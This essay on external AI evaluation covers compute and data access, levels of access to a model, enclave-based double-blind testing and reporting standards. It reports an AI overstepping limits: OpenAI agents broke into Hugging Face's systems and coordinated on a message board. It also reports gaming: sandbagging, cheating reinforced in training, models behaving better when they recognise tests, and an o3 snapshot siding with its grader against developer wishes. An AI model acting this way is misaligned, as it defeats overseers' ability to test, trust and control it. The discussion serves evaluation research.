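The United States runs a pilot of a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to shared computing. Allen and Taufer report that it supported about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years, though the pilot covers far more than evaluation. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for an operations centre to make the arrangement permanent. Public provision doesn't automatically reach the researchers with the fewest resources. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities (R1) made up about 71% of users of national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

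Britain's AI Security Institute has a more specialised scheme, the Alignment Project, which offers grants and computing power for research on making AI systems act as people intend. Such competitions suit studies with a definite plan better than tests of each new model in the week it comes out, because nobody can write the application in advance and time on a cluster doesn't cover the fees for using a model.

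Credits from the developers cover those fees, though the company being tested can stop providing them. Besides their programmes for safety researchers, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving credits to ordinary subscribers in October 2026. Willison reports that people on plans of $100, $200 or $500 a month now get the same amount in credits to run models through their own software. These credits reach far more people than any grant, and nobody has to approve the research. But $200 covers one pass of *DISCERN* with GPT-6 Astra and falls short of the $235 needed for an average attempt at an OWE-Bench task.

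Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the most widely accessible. They also let researchers examine their internals, and a developer can't withdraw or alter a copy that a researcher has already downloaded. This makes tests easier to repeat, since Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind a given name without notice. Open models can also be very cheap. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $1.37 per OWE-Bench attempt, or about $285 for all 208 attempts.

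It is less clear how much open models reveal about the frontier. Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights its developer Moonshot had promised to release by 4 November, a score of 55, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 53. On OWE-Bench, however, Kimi scored 13.6% and Astra 44.2%. An open model can therefore match a closed one on a broad index and still be far behind on long tasks. Researchers also can't use an open model to test whether the safeguards on another company's commercial product work. The largest open models won't fit on the equipment that Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents described, so many academics would have to pay a hosting company by the token after all.

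Sharing results also saves money. Kapoor and colleagues published the full logs of their 21,730 runs, which other researchers can search for new kinds of failure without paying to repeat the runs. This only works for behaviour that occurred in the original tests, but I expect few other ways of cutting costs to help a small group as much.

### Is scarcity good for academics?

Some people doubt that the compute gap does much harm. Allen and Taufer, who are mostly worried about the gap, grant that academics have often responded creatively to a lack of resources and developed ideas that others later scaled up. There is decent evidence for this. Khandelwal and colleagues combined known methods for saving memory and time, and found that they could train Pythia-1B with about a third of the computation its creators had used. The most important part of a new test is also often an idea, and coming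 up with the one behind the honesty benchmark MASK did not require large amounts of computing power.

The benefits of scarce computing power are easy to overrate because we can read the clever papers it inspired but not the results of experiments it prevented. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 57.4% of respondents said that in the previous year they had been unable to run experiments important to one of their projects. Some may have found a better idea as a result, but others presumably dropped the question. Controlled comparisons like those that corrected the record on CLIP are obvious candidates to drop because they are expensive and unglamorous.

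Cheaper testing methods also depend on someone else paying for full test runs. To know which 100 questions can stand in for 14,000, a researcher needs the results of many models on all 14,000. If only companies can afford the full runs, outside researchers can shorten a test only where companies have published sufficiently detailed results.

A shortage of computing power seems to do little to stop researchers from inventing tests, but it makes it much harder to run them on the newest models with enough money and repetitions for others to trust the scores. Gundlach and colleagues think the expense has already helped private firms such as Artificial Analysis take over work that universities can't afford. These firms are also outside the frontier AI companies, so outside influence won't necessarily shrink. But they share only some of what they know, and Gundlach and colleagues had to reconstruct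 Artificial Analysis's past prices from old copies of its website.

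## Experiments and technical studies: access to models and data

A research team with enough money can ask a commercial model as many questions as it likes. But the team usually has to wait until the model is on sale, and even then it sees only what any other customer sees. The conclusions it can draw from a test depend on what else the developer lets it examine, change and ask about.

### Black, grey and white boxes

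Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths of access to a model:

- Black-box access lets an evaluator send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals and some ability to alter the model. The evaluator may see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each token, or may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples.
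- White-box access opens up the internals completely. The evaluator can read and change the activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer) and use gradients, which show how a small change in one of those numbers would affect the result.

A developer can give evaluators white-box access to a model through an interface while keeping the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, on its own servers.

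Black-box access covers both a student with a chatbot account and a government institute testing an unreleased model with no safeguards. Before release, a developer can give evaluators a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and can switch off the separate filters that screen prompts and answers. This still counts as black-box access because the evaluators see only text.

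Log-probabilities are an example of what the next step adds. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving a dangerous one-word answer. An evaluator who asks the question 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing that answer (0.99 to the power of 100), but one who can read the log-probabilities finds the 1% with a single query. The advantage is smaller for long answers, because a dangerous answer can be worded in many ways and the evaluator would have to add up the probabilities of all of them.

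### Three access levels and the EU's code

Evaluators need information and time as well as deep access to a model. Someone who can read every activation but has only three days may learn less than someone with ordinary access and two months. Charnock and colleagues therefore define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, that combine model access, information and time. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

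| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Term in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, snapshots from training, raw chain of thought and filters that can be switched off | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions), topics included in or left out of training, assertions about in-house results, facts about safeguards | At least 20 business days | "best practice" |
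| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, the filters' responses | Detailed description of in-house test methods, non-public settings for tools | At least 20 business days | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | Full access to activations and gradients, training towards an objective the evaluator defines, direct access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | "more innovative" |

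The last column matches the access levels to standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The code accepts three standards of appropriateness but doesn't spell out what each involves, so Charnock and colleagues inferred the matches from other passages. For example, the code says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. It also requires developers to give outsiders the model version with the fewest safeguards, along with its chains of thought, for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should get the same access before release, since the security risk is about the same. They put white-box access at the top because, as far as they could tell in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model.

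Their reading is reasonable, but it is not the EU's. They used only public information about what companies provide, and they warn that following "best practice" or "the state of the art" does not guarantee compliance.

"Best practice" is a slightly odd name for the lowest level, AL1, and developers often fell short even of that. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, roughly a quarter of the 20 business days AL1 calls for. No company appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 days, or more information about training data than AL1 requires. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless consider AL2 clearly within the companies' reach.

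*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, adopted the three levels four months later but defined them differently. It puts the raw chain of thought and the system prompt at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put both at AL1. Readers therefore learn little when an evaluator reports "AL1 access" without listing what that included.

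### What a low score means

Suppose a model answers only 12 out of 100 questions correctly on a test about growing dangerous viruses. It may be unable to do better. It may be refusing, openly or by giving vague answers. Or the evaluator may have elicited its abilities poorly, for instance with a harness that cuts it off too early. Only the first explanation is reassuring, because someone else could get past a refusal or build a better harness.

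An evaluator with the public product can count the open refusals, but can't tell whether a vague answer reflects ignorance or caution.

At AL1, the evaluator can give the same test to the helpful-only version with the filters off. If the score jumps to 60, the public version was mostly refusing, and anyone who defeats the safeguards can get the knowledge. If the score stays at 12, refusal is an unlikely explanation, but the model may lack the capability or the evaluator may have elicited it poorly. The chain of thought may help distinguish these two, for example by showing that the model had a sensible plan but a broken tool stopped it. The evaluator can also ask whether the developer's own results contradict the low score. OpenAI once assured METR that they did not, but evaluators have to take such assurances on trust.

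At AL2, the evaluator can fine-tune the model on a few correct answers and test it again on different questions. If the score rises to 55, the original test probably missed an ability the model already had, since a handful of examples is unlikely to have taught it virology. This approach has some experimental support. UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025) announced a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that prompting did not reliably draw out the hidden ability, while training on a single correct demonstration consistently did. However, this training sometimes also raised the scores of models that had hidden nothing.

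So a jump in score after fine-tuning does not prove that the model was holding back on purpose. That may not matter much for a test of dangerous abilities, because someone who could fine-tune the model would get 55, whatever the reason for the original score of 12.

At AL3, the evaluator can look for signs in the activations that the model represents the right answer while giving a wrong one, or that it has recognised the test. They can also read the developer's full transcripts and check how much virology was in the training data. If the score is still 12 after fine-tuning, the developer's best efforts scored no higher, and the training data contained almost no virology, the evaluator can be fairly confident that the model is incapable.

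One properly obtained high score establishes that a model has an ability. A low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the result depends on how well evaluators tried to raise the score, and even after thorough attempts someone may invent a better elicitation method next year. More access helps mainly by letting researchers rule out other explanations for low scores, which are the scores a developer would cite to justify a release.

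### Models that recognise a test

Testing is harder than in the virus example if the model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that this makes black-box tests for deception unreliable. Apollo specialises in testing whether models deceive people. It wrote the post with AVERI, an auditing institute launched in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI.

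Roughly, the argument is that a deceptive model able to recognise tests could behave well in all of them and badly afterwards. An evaluator who can read the chain of thought will catch the model if it writes "this looks like a test", but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. On this argument, evaluators need to see activations, and ideally to weaken the model's internal representation of being in a test and then watch what it does.

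Developers' system cards record models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, writing that they might be in a test. A joint experiment by Apollo and OpenAI found evidence that such speculation changes behaviour. The researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages about being tested, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning directly.

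Apollo relies on Anthropic for evidence of evaluation awareness that a model does not put in writing. Using probes (simple classifiers trained on activations), Anthropic found unwritten signs of this awareness in 6.5% of cases for Claude Mythos Preview, while the model mentioned it in 0.8%. A different technique, which translates activations into text, gave a figure of 16%. Anthropic also suppressed internal representations related to evaluation awareness in two models and saw some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour.

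These results give weaker support for giving outsiders white-box access. The clearest causal evidence comes from the o3 experiment, which required the ability to edit the model's reasoning. Ordinary customers lack that ability, but it falls short of white-box access because it doesn't require activations. The evidence from activations came from a developer studying its own models over a period that it controlled. None of these examples compared outside evaluators who had white-box access with equally skilled ones who didn't, so we don't know how much more the former would find in the few weeks they might get. Some of the 6.5% may also be false alarms from the probe.

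Apollo Research makes two further claims in the post without providing measurements. The first is that signals in activations are harder to suppress through training than signals in written output. This is plausible, but it may depend on whether developers start training against the probes. The second is that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. This is a sensible precaution, but it goes well beyond the reported rates. Apollo says it evaluates models for all the frontier developers, and it would benefit from the access it recommends.

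Apollo's request for parity depends on fewer assumptions, because a developer that uses a tool to suppress evaluation awareness in its own safety tests has already accepted that the tool is worth using. In that case, Apollo wants outside evaluators to get an equivalent tool, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

### Training data, usage records and test transcripts

People who ask for "access to data" may have quite different things in mind.

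Training data, the material a model learns from, can show whether the model had a chance to pick up a dangerous skill and whether it had already seen the test questions. For models that learn by trial and error, the data also includes the practice tasks, the rewards and the records of the model's attempts, which help show what behaviour the training encouraged.

Usage records are logs of people's conversations with a model. They can show what people use it for and how often something goes wrong. An honesty test may find that a model lies in 30% of high-pressure scenarios, but only usage records could show how often customers create such scenarios. Because the conversations are private, developers have a legitimate reason to withhold the records.

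Test transcripts are step-by-step records of what a model did in an evaluation. They show whether the score reflects the model's ability, since a zero could come from a refusal, a crash or a failed attempt at the task.

Access to records of a model's behaviour does not necessarily let researchers study how that behaviour arose in training. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises and published their findings through METR. They used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the message board on which the agents had communicated, according to MINT Research's newsletter, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. But the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The public learned about that only from OpenAI, which reported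 that complex cheating had become more common during a training run and that the training had then reinforced it.

Apollo wants outsiders to be able to investigate such questions themselves. In July 2026 it proposed that they examine snapshots of a model from partway through training, then the training data, and finally the record of how the developer responded to warning signs. Earlier snapshots matter because bad behaviour might appear during training and then become invisible before the final version, which is the one everybody tests. Apollo has studied snapshots from an o3 training run that included no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late snapshot sided with its grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. This shows that the tendency can change a great deal during training, but not that it can disappear from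 view, which is the part of Apollo's argument that matters most for testing final versions.

Developers examine their own training data, with mixed success. Anthropic acknowledged that its checks for Claude Mythos Preview did not catch some faulty practice tasks until after the model had trained on them. An outside reviewer might have missed them too, but would have been under less pressure to keep the training run on schedule.

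### The risk to the developer

The security objection to outside testing gets stronger as access gets deeper. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, including people from frontier developers, and sorted the security risks into seven categories. An attacker might steal a working copy of the model, learn enough to rebuild it, tamper with it, or find ways around its safeguards. Someone might leak material by accident or lose control of a password, or an account might stay open after the evaluation ends.

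Only one of their main examples began with a developer giving a model to outside researchers. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the whole model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. The other cases come from elsewhere, such as the theft of login tokens from a sales software company. Hurel and colleagues are open about this. They say that their examples are not necessarily specific to outside evaluation and that some of the threats are hypothetical. (Google supported the project, though the report's conclusions are hardly a developer's wish list.)

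The short list of incidents is only mildly reassuring, because very few outsiders have had deep access to a closed model. Even partial, grey-box access through an interface carries some risk of leaking secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which researchers used log-probabilities to recover details of a commercial model's architecture.

Still, the objection is mostly about how to provide access. The LLaMA leak happened because Meta sent out the weights, and an interface that kept them on Meta's servers would have prevented it. Charnock and colleagues also suggest accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything an evaluator does, and document rooms on the developer's premises. Hurel and colleagues similarly conclude that protections should match the particular risk rather than impose a blanket restriction.

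### The risk to the test

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions confidential. When they test a model through the developer's interface, the questions arrive on the developer's computers. If the developer trains on them, deliberately or by accident, even a private benchmark has the common problem of testing models on questions that were in their training data.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, a post for Google DeepMind, say that contracts and agreements not to log prompts have long kept outsiders' questions confidential. However, the evaluator has no easy way to check that the developer is complying. Another solution is to run the model somewhere neutral, as NIST does in a new programme that tests volunteered models on data NIST keeps sealed off, initially for image analysis. But the owner of a frontier model would be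 reluctant to send it anywhere. According to the technical report on DeepMind's pilot, there was no known case of a developer handing over unencrypted frontier weights so that an evaluator could protect a benchmark.

### A test that the developer could not read

The pilot tried to protect both sides. It relied on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* explains is a region of a processor whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the non-profit supplied the software that coordinated the process. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and AVERI ran the evaluation with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The prompts came from a reserve set for AILuminate, the consortium's jointly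 developed safety benchmark.

The technical report, as MINT Research summarises it, sets out a procedure along these lines:

1. Each side submits the code it wants to run in the enclave. It may black out sections that contain trade secrets.
2. Software checks that the blacked-out sections use only functions from an approved list, none of which can reach the network. The evaluator can then accept code it can't read, because that code has no way to carry the prompts out.
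3. The hardware produces an attestation, which is a signed statement of what software the enclave is running. Both sides check it and approve the run.
4. The model's weights and the prompts enter the enclave in encrypted form.
5. The model answers the prompts inside the enclave.
6. The answers go only to the party that both sides chose in advance. In this case AVERI alone decrypted and graded them, and then gave Google a confidential report.

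Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to the participants, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses.

The 2026 pilot protected material that the parties actually wanted to keep secret, which was a big advance on a 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. The earlier trial used GPT-2 (a small public model from 2019) and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins for the secrets.

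It did not remove the need to trust Google, though. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite in a form the system could check, so AVERI knowingly accepted code that nobody had fully inspected. The enclave ran in Google's cloud, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the underlying system software to confirm that it matched what Google had published. These gaps would trouble an evaluator who suspected Google of deliberate cheating much more than one who was mainly worried about prompts ending up in a training set by accident.

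The model was small enough to run on a single processor. Larger ones will need secure clusters, which the team names as its next goal. The technical report says the main expense was lawyers' and engineers' time for agreements and code review, not computing, and cites measurements by Nvidia that put the slowdown below 5%. The legal and engineering expense might fall as the parties reuse contracts, but for now it favours organisations with legal departments.

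The participants published the method without a safety score. It would have been useful to know whether Gemini did worse on the hidden prompts than on familiar ones. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that each language has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones, which makes AILuminate well suited to this comparison. A much lower score on the private prompts would be a sign that a developer had trained for the test.

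The pilot also limited AVERI to sending prompts and reading answers, which is black-box access with better privacy. In principle, an enclave could also run an evaluator's code on the model's activations and release only a summary, which would partly provide what Apollo wants while keeping the weights secret. Nobody tried this in the pilot, and checking that the summary didn't leak anything would be much harder than checking a set of answers.

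### How much confidence an audit can support

Access levels (AL) describe what an evaluator receives. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describes how far readers can trust the evaluator's report. At higher levels, auditors rely less on the company's word.

AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mainly about one system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything significant.

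For the model that scored 12 out of 100, an AAL-1 audit might support the statement that the version the company supplied got that score under certain conditions. Readers would have to assume that the company supplied the right version and didn't hide a higher score. At AAL-2, the auditors might compare the result with internal records and interview the staff who ran the company's own tests. They might also ask about more capable models that the company uses internally but hasn't released. An AAL-4 audit's findings would have to remain valid even if the company had deliberately supplied a weakened model.

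Deep access to a model doesn't guarantee high assurance. An evaluator could have every activation and gradient and still be unable to confirm that customers are using the same model. Interviews and internal records can raise assurance without revealing more about the model's internals. Secure enclaves could eventually help, because evaluators could rely on an attestation of which program ran instead of the company's word, as long as someone other than the company vouches for the attestation.

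Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The baseline is modest, since it has already been met, but most assessments still use only public products and information.

A change to a model or the software around it can make the conclusions of even a very thorough audit misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. They would have auditors study slow-changing areas such as governance at intervals, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor the model's behaviour continuously. That would require access for much longer than the 20 business days in the EU's code.

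## Studies of published reports: what developers test and what outsiders test

Most of what the public knows about a developer's own tests comes from the documents it publishes with a new model. Researchers can grade these documents and outsiders' papers by how much they disclose. The grades show who reports on which subjects, but not what a company tested and didn't disclose.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, graded 186 reports that developers had issued at release and 248 sources that appeared afterwards. Outsiders alone produced 211 of the later sources. The study covers seven social impacts, from bias to the working conditions of the people who label data. Each source got a score from 0 to 3 for its treatment of a subject:

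- 0 means that it reported no evaluation.
- 1 means a vague mention, such as "we check for bias".
- 2 means a concrete result, such as a percentage on a named benchmark, with little about the method.
- 3 means enough detail for a reader to understand the result in context.

Sixteen volunteers did the grading, and two of them independently graded each of 390 items. The two grades matched exactly on 85% of these items and differed by more than one point on only 15.

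### Silence and detail

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations 2.64. The table shows how often release reports left a subject out, and how many outside evaluations the team found. (The last column counts each model separately, so a paper that tests ten models can count ten times.)

| Subject | Release reports with nothing on it | Outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
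| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Labour of data workers and moderators | 92% | 0 |

The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 is partly due to the scoring. A developer's report gets a zero for every subject it omits, while an outside paper on bias isn't marked down for omitting privacy. Outside papers also had to be peer-reviewed to count, and reviewers expect a description of the method. The published totals imply that release reports that covered bias averaged about 2.1 on it, compared with at least 2.8 for outside papers. So outsiders give more detail, but most of the overall gap comes from subjects that developers' reports omit.

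A fairer comparison uses cases where both sides tested the same model on the same benchmark. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a later project by many of the same researchers, found 180 such pairs and checked whether each record included basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. Developers' records had none of these settings. Outsiders' records again did better, but had only 16.6% of them. The records come from a database that draws heavily on automatic imports, which may have missed settings that the original documents gave.

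Neither project establishes that the outsiders' tests are better. A badly designed test can score 3 if its designers describe it fully.

Reporting on environmental impact has clearly declined. Release reports for 17 models from 2022 averaged about 1.7 out of 3 on this subject, compared with about 0.2 for 47 models from the first three quarters of 2025. The mix of developers changed between those periods, but individual companies also reported less on some subjects. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for its OPT model and the first two Llama models, but only vaguely for its most recent release. Reuel and colleagues also describe a general decline in reporting on bias, but this is less convincing because the average in the last quarter they covered was the highest since early 2023.

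They also interviewed ten people, five of whom worked at for-profit companies. One of the five said that companies often run evaluations only if they help sell a product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Another said that the environment had become a touchy subject, so companies preferred to report nothing. These explanations are plausible, but the team recruited people through its own contacts and showed them charts of the trends before asking them for explanations. Their answers are therefore informed guesses about the decline and don't independently confirm it.

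### What only developers can supply

Anyone with an account can test a chatbot for bias. Estimating the emissions from its training requires facts that an account doesn't provide:

emissions = electricity used × carbon emitted per unit of electricity

Suppose training a model took 10 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. This would emit 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide on a clean grid that emits 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, and 5,000 tonnes on a grid that emits 500 grams. To estimate emissions, an outsider therefore needs to know how much electricity the developer used and where. Even the developer may not know the location because, according to one interviewee, some computing providers won't disclose a data centre's postcode.

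Outsiders also depend on developers to learn how many people labelled the training data, in which countries, for what pay and on which tasks. This probably explains the zero in the table. More money or computing power for outside researchers would produce more bias tests but would do little for subjects where the evidence is in a company's accounts and contracts. Developers sometimes publish such facts later. Environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large came out six to 18 months after release, when many customers had presumably already chosen a model.

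The study provides much less information about catastrophic risks. Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluations with bodies such as METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, because those concern subjects outside the study's seven, such as biosecurity. Some developers report most on these subjects. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the non-profit's comparison of seven developers, lists more than ten biological and chemical evaluations in the system card for Claude Opus 4, described in considerable detail, and none for DeepSeek's R1. The 0.77 figure therefore does not measure how openly developers report on safety in general.

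### Who ought to write which test

In the Oxford memo *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) ask how governments should divide the work of developing evaluations. They compare four arrangements: a government institute writes the test, the institute writes it with hired experts, outsiders write it with a grant, or the AI company writes it.

The memo refers to nine criteria for choosing between them but numbers only eight. Four concern the risk: how rare the necessary expertise is, whether the work needs classified information, how urgent the test is, and how important it is that the test's writer has an incentive to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it needs, what it costs, which technical skills it takes, and how easily others can verify that the test works. The worked examples also cover how uncertain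 the risk is and how standardised the methods are.

A government would first use the criteria to identify who can write the test, then ask which of these candidates would be quickest and which are independent enough. If a capable candidate has a conflict of interest, the government should ask whether it would notice a test that didn't work.

Thurnherr and colleagues assign government institutes the task of testing, with deep access to a model, whether it can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, because the test may need classified information and the potential harm is enormous. Testing whether a model helps people with unclassified biology requires experts but no classified information. For that, they would fund several outside groups and possibly also require companies to write tests that others can verify.

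The usual method for the second case is a human uplift trial, which compares people who have the model's help with people who have only the internet. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found one biological trial among the seven developers, run by Anthropic. Under the memo's scheme, outsiders would have done much of this work, but if Anthropic had waited for them, there might have been no trial.

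The criteria seem to fit the testing outsiders already do for bias and sensitive content, since those tests need no confidential information and other people can check them. Environmental and labour reporting is harder to assign because only the developers have the facts, and they have a reason to withhold them. The memo suggests that governments could require companies to publish redacted reports on their evaluations and give public bodies fuller ones. That would help here only if the reports also had to cover environmental impact and working conditions.

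The comparison is inexact because the memo is about who writes a test, while the social-impact study records who reports the result. When a developer runs a university's benchmark, the study counts that evaluation as first-party work.

### STREAM and the biology tests

Some outsiders have tried to influence how developers report their tests, whoever wrote them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. The team came from METR, SecureBio, Stanford and the research centre GovAI, and consulted 23 experts, some of them at frontier developers. STREAM's checklist has six parts:

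1. *Threat relevance.* Which danger does the test concern, and what result would indicate that the model has the ability or lacks it?
2. *Construction and grading.* How many questions are there, of what type, and who or what marks the answers?
3. *Elicitation.* Which version of the model did the developer test, with which safeguards on, and how hard did it try to get a good performance?
4. *Performance.* What are the typical and best scores, how uncertain are they, and how many runs are behind them?
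5. *Baseline.* How well do people do on the same test, and who were they?
6. *Interpretation.* What does the developer conclude, what evidence would change its mind, and how long did it have to study the results before release?

Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 12 out of 100 virology questions correctly. The first part of the checklist covers what score would have worried the developer. A developer that never states this score could call 12 reassuring this year and 60 reassuring next year. The fifth part would show whether virologists typically answer 15 or 90 correctly.

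If an answer might help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues would let the developer omit it from the public report, provided that the developer gives it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes a statement from that body.

Claude Opus 4's system card shows how the questions work in practice. It does well on safeguards because Anthropic said that it had tested a helpful-only version, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). It is weaker on elicitation. The institute found no mention of fine-tuning the model for particular subjects, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic never tried this or tried it and didn't report it.

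STREAM's first version does not cover uplift trials, but most of its questions apply to them too. According to Anthropic's card, two contractors supplied the participants, in groups of eight to ten, and the consultancy Deloitte used a detailed rubric to grade their plans for acquiring a biological weapon. These details answer much of the STREAM material on people and grading. STREAM's questions about uncertainty also matter here because the groups are small. With nine people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the group averages is about one standard deviation either way, so a trial of this size can detect a very large effect but can easily miss a moderate one.

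McCaslin and colleagues complain that developers sometimes modify published benchmarks significantly without explaining the changes clearly, and they cite OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI took ProtocolQA, an outside benchmark of laboratory procedures, and made its multiple-choice questions open-ended so that the test would be harder and more realistic. This may well have improved the test, but readers could not compare o3's score with the published multiple-choice results.

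There is little evidence on whether developers have followed STREAM. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies it to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and finds that each gave some useful details that the other two left out. This suggests that STREAM's criteria are feasible, since many of the details it calls for already appeared in at least one of the three reports. But those reports came out in the spring of 2025 and STREAM in August, so they can't show whether it changed what developers disclose. Testing that would require grading later reports the same way, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison. So far, STREAM has reached only the first degree of adoption, use by other researchers.

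Full compliance would also leave out many tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* estimates that benchmarks made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. By this estimate, more than half of Anthropic's tests were of kinds the first version does not cover.

### A common format and an index

STREAM depends on developers to fill in the answers. *Evaluation Cards*, from June 2026, instead assembles a record from public information and marks what is missing. Its database has about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

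The card traces each score to the specific test behind it. For the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH", it lists the firm Artificial Analysis, a 500-question version of the benchmark, the advanced questions within that version, and accuracy as the measure. The card also shows whether someone could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other reports of the score agree.

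Such disagreements are rarely visible, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. The threshold does not account for chance, so some of these differences may be noise, especially on small benchmarks. Still, they are a good reason to be wary of scores that nobody has checked.

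The format has reached the first degree of adoption at most. The database contains developers' results, but the developers have not necessarily adopted the format. The team says it is working on integration with Hugging Face, a model-hosting company, and is in contact with the American and British government institutes. If Hugging Face displayed the cards by default, the format could spread without any developer agreeing to it.

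The Foundation Model Transparency Index puts pressure on developers by grading them publicly. Its 100 indicators cover a model's whole supply chain, and the May 2024 edition applied them to 14 models. It treats risk evaluations only broadly, for instance by checking whether a developer reports any evaluation of unintentional harm. Reuel and colleagues took candidate models from the index and designed their study to fill in the detail it lacks, which is another example of the first degree of influence. It is harder to say whether the index has led developers to disclose more, because a company whose score rises may have been responding to customers or a new law.

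The same few people contributed to much of this work. Anka Reuel led the social-impact study and *Evaluation Cards* with colleagues, and co-wrote the Oxford memo. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio worked on the memo and STREAM, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on STREAM and the index. Reuel was also a vice-chair for the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, so some of these ideas may reach developers through people who help draft rules, even if no developer adopts any of the formats.

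## Case histories: outside benchmarks that became common measures

Outsiders' proposals for better reporting, such as STREAM, have so far had little visible effect on what developers publish. A few outside benchmarks have had far more, and developers cite results from them when they launch a model. The history of each benchmark shows who changed its method and who could have stopped them, information that citation counts and graded reports leave out.

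### SWE-bench, from Princeton to OpenAI

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real software. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released it in October 2023 (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, *SWE-bench*). They started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects. They kept only changes that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported problem, and that came with new tests, at least one of which failed before the change and passed afterwards. This left 2,294 tasks.

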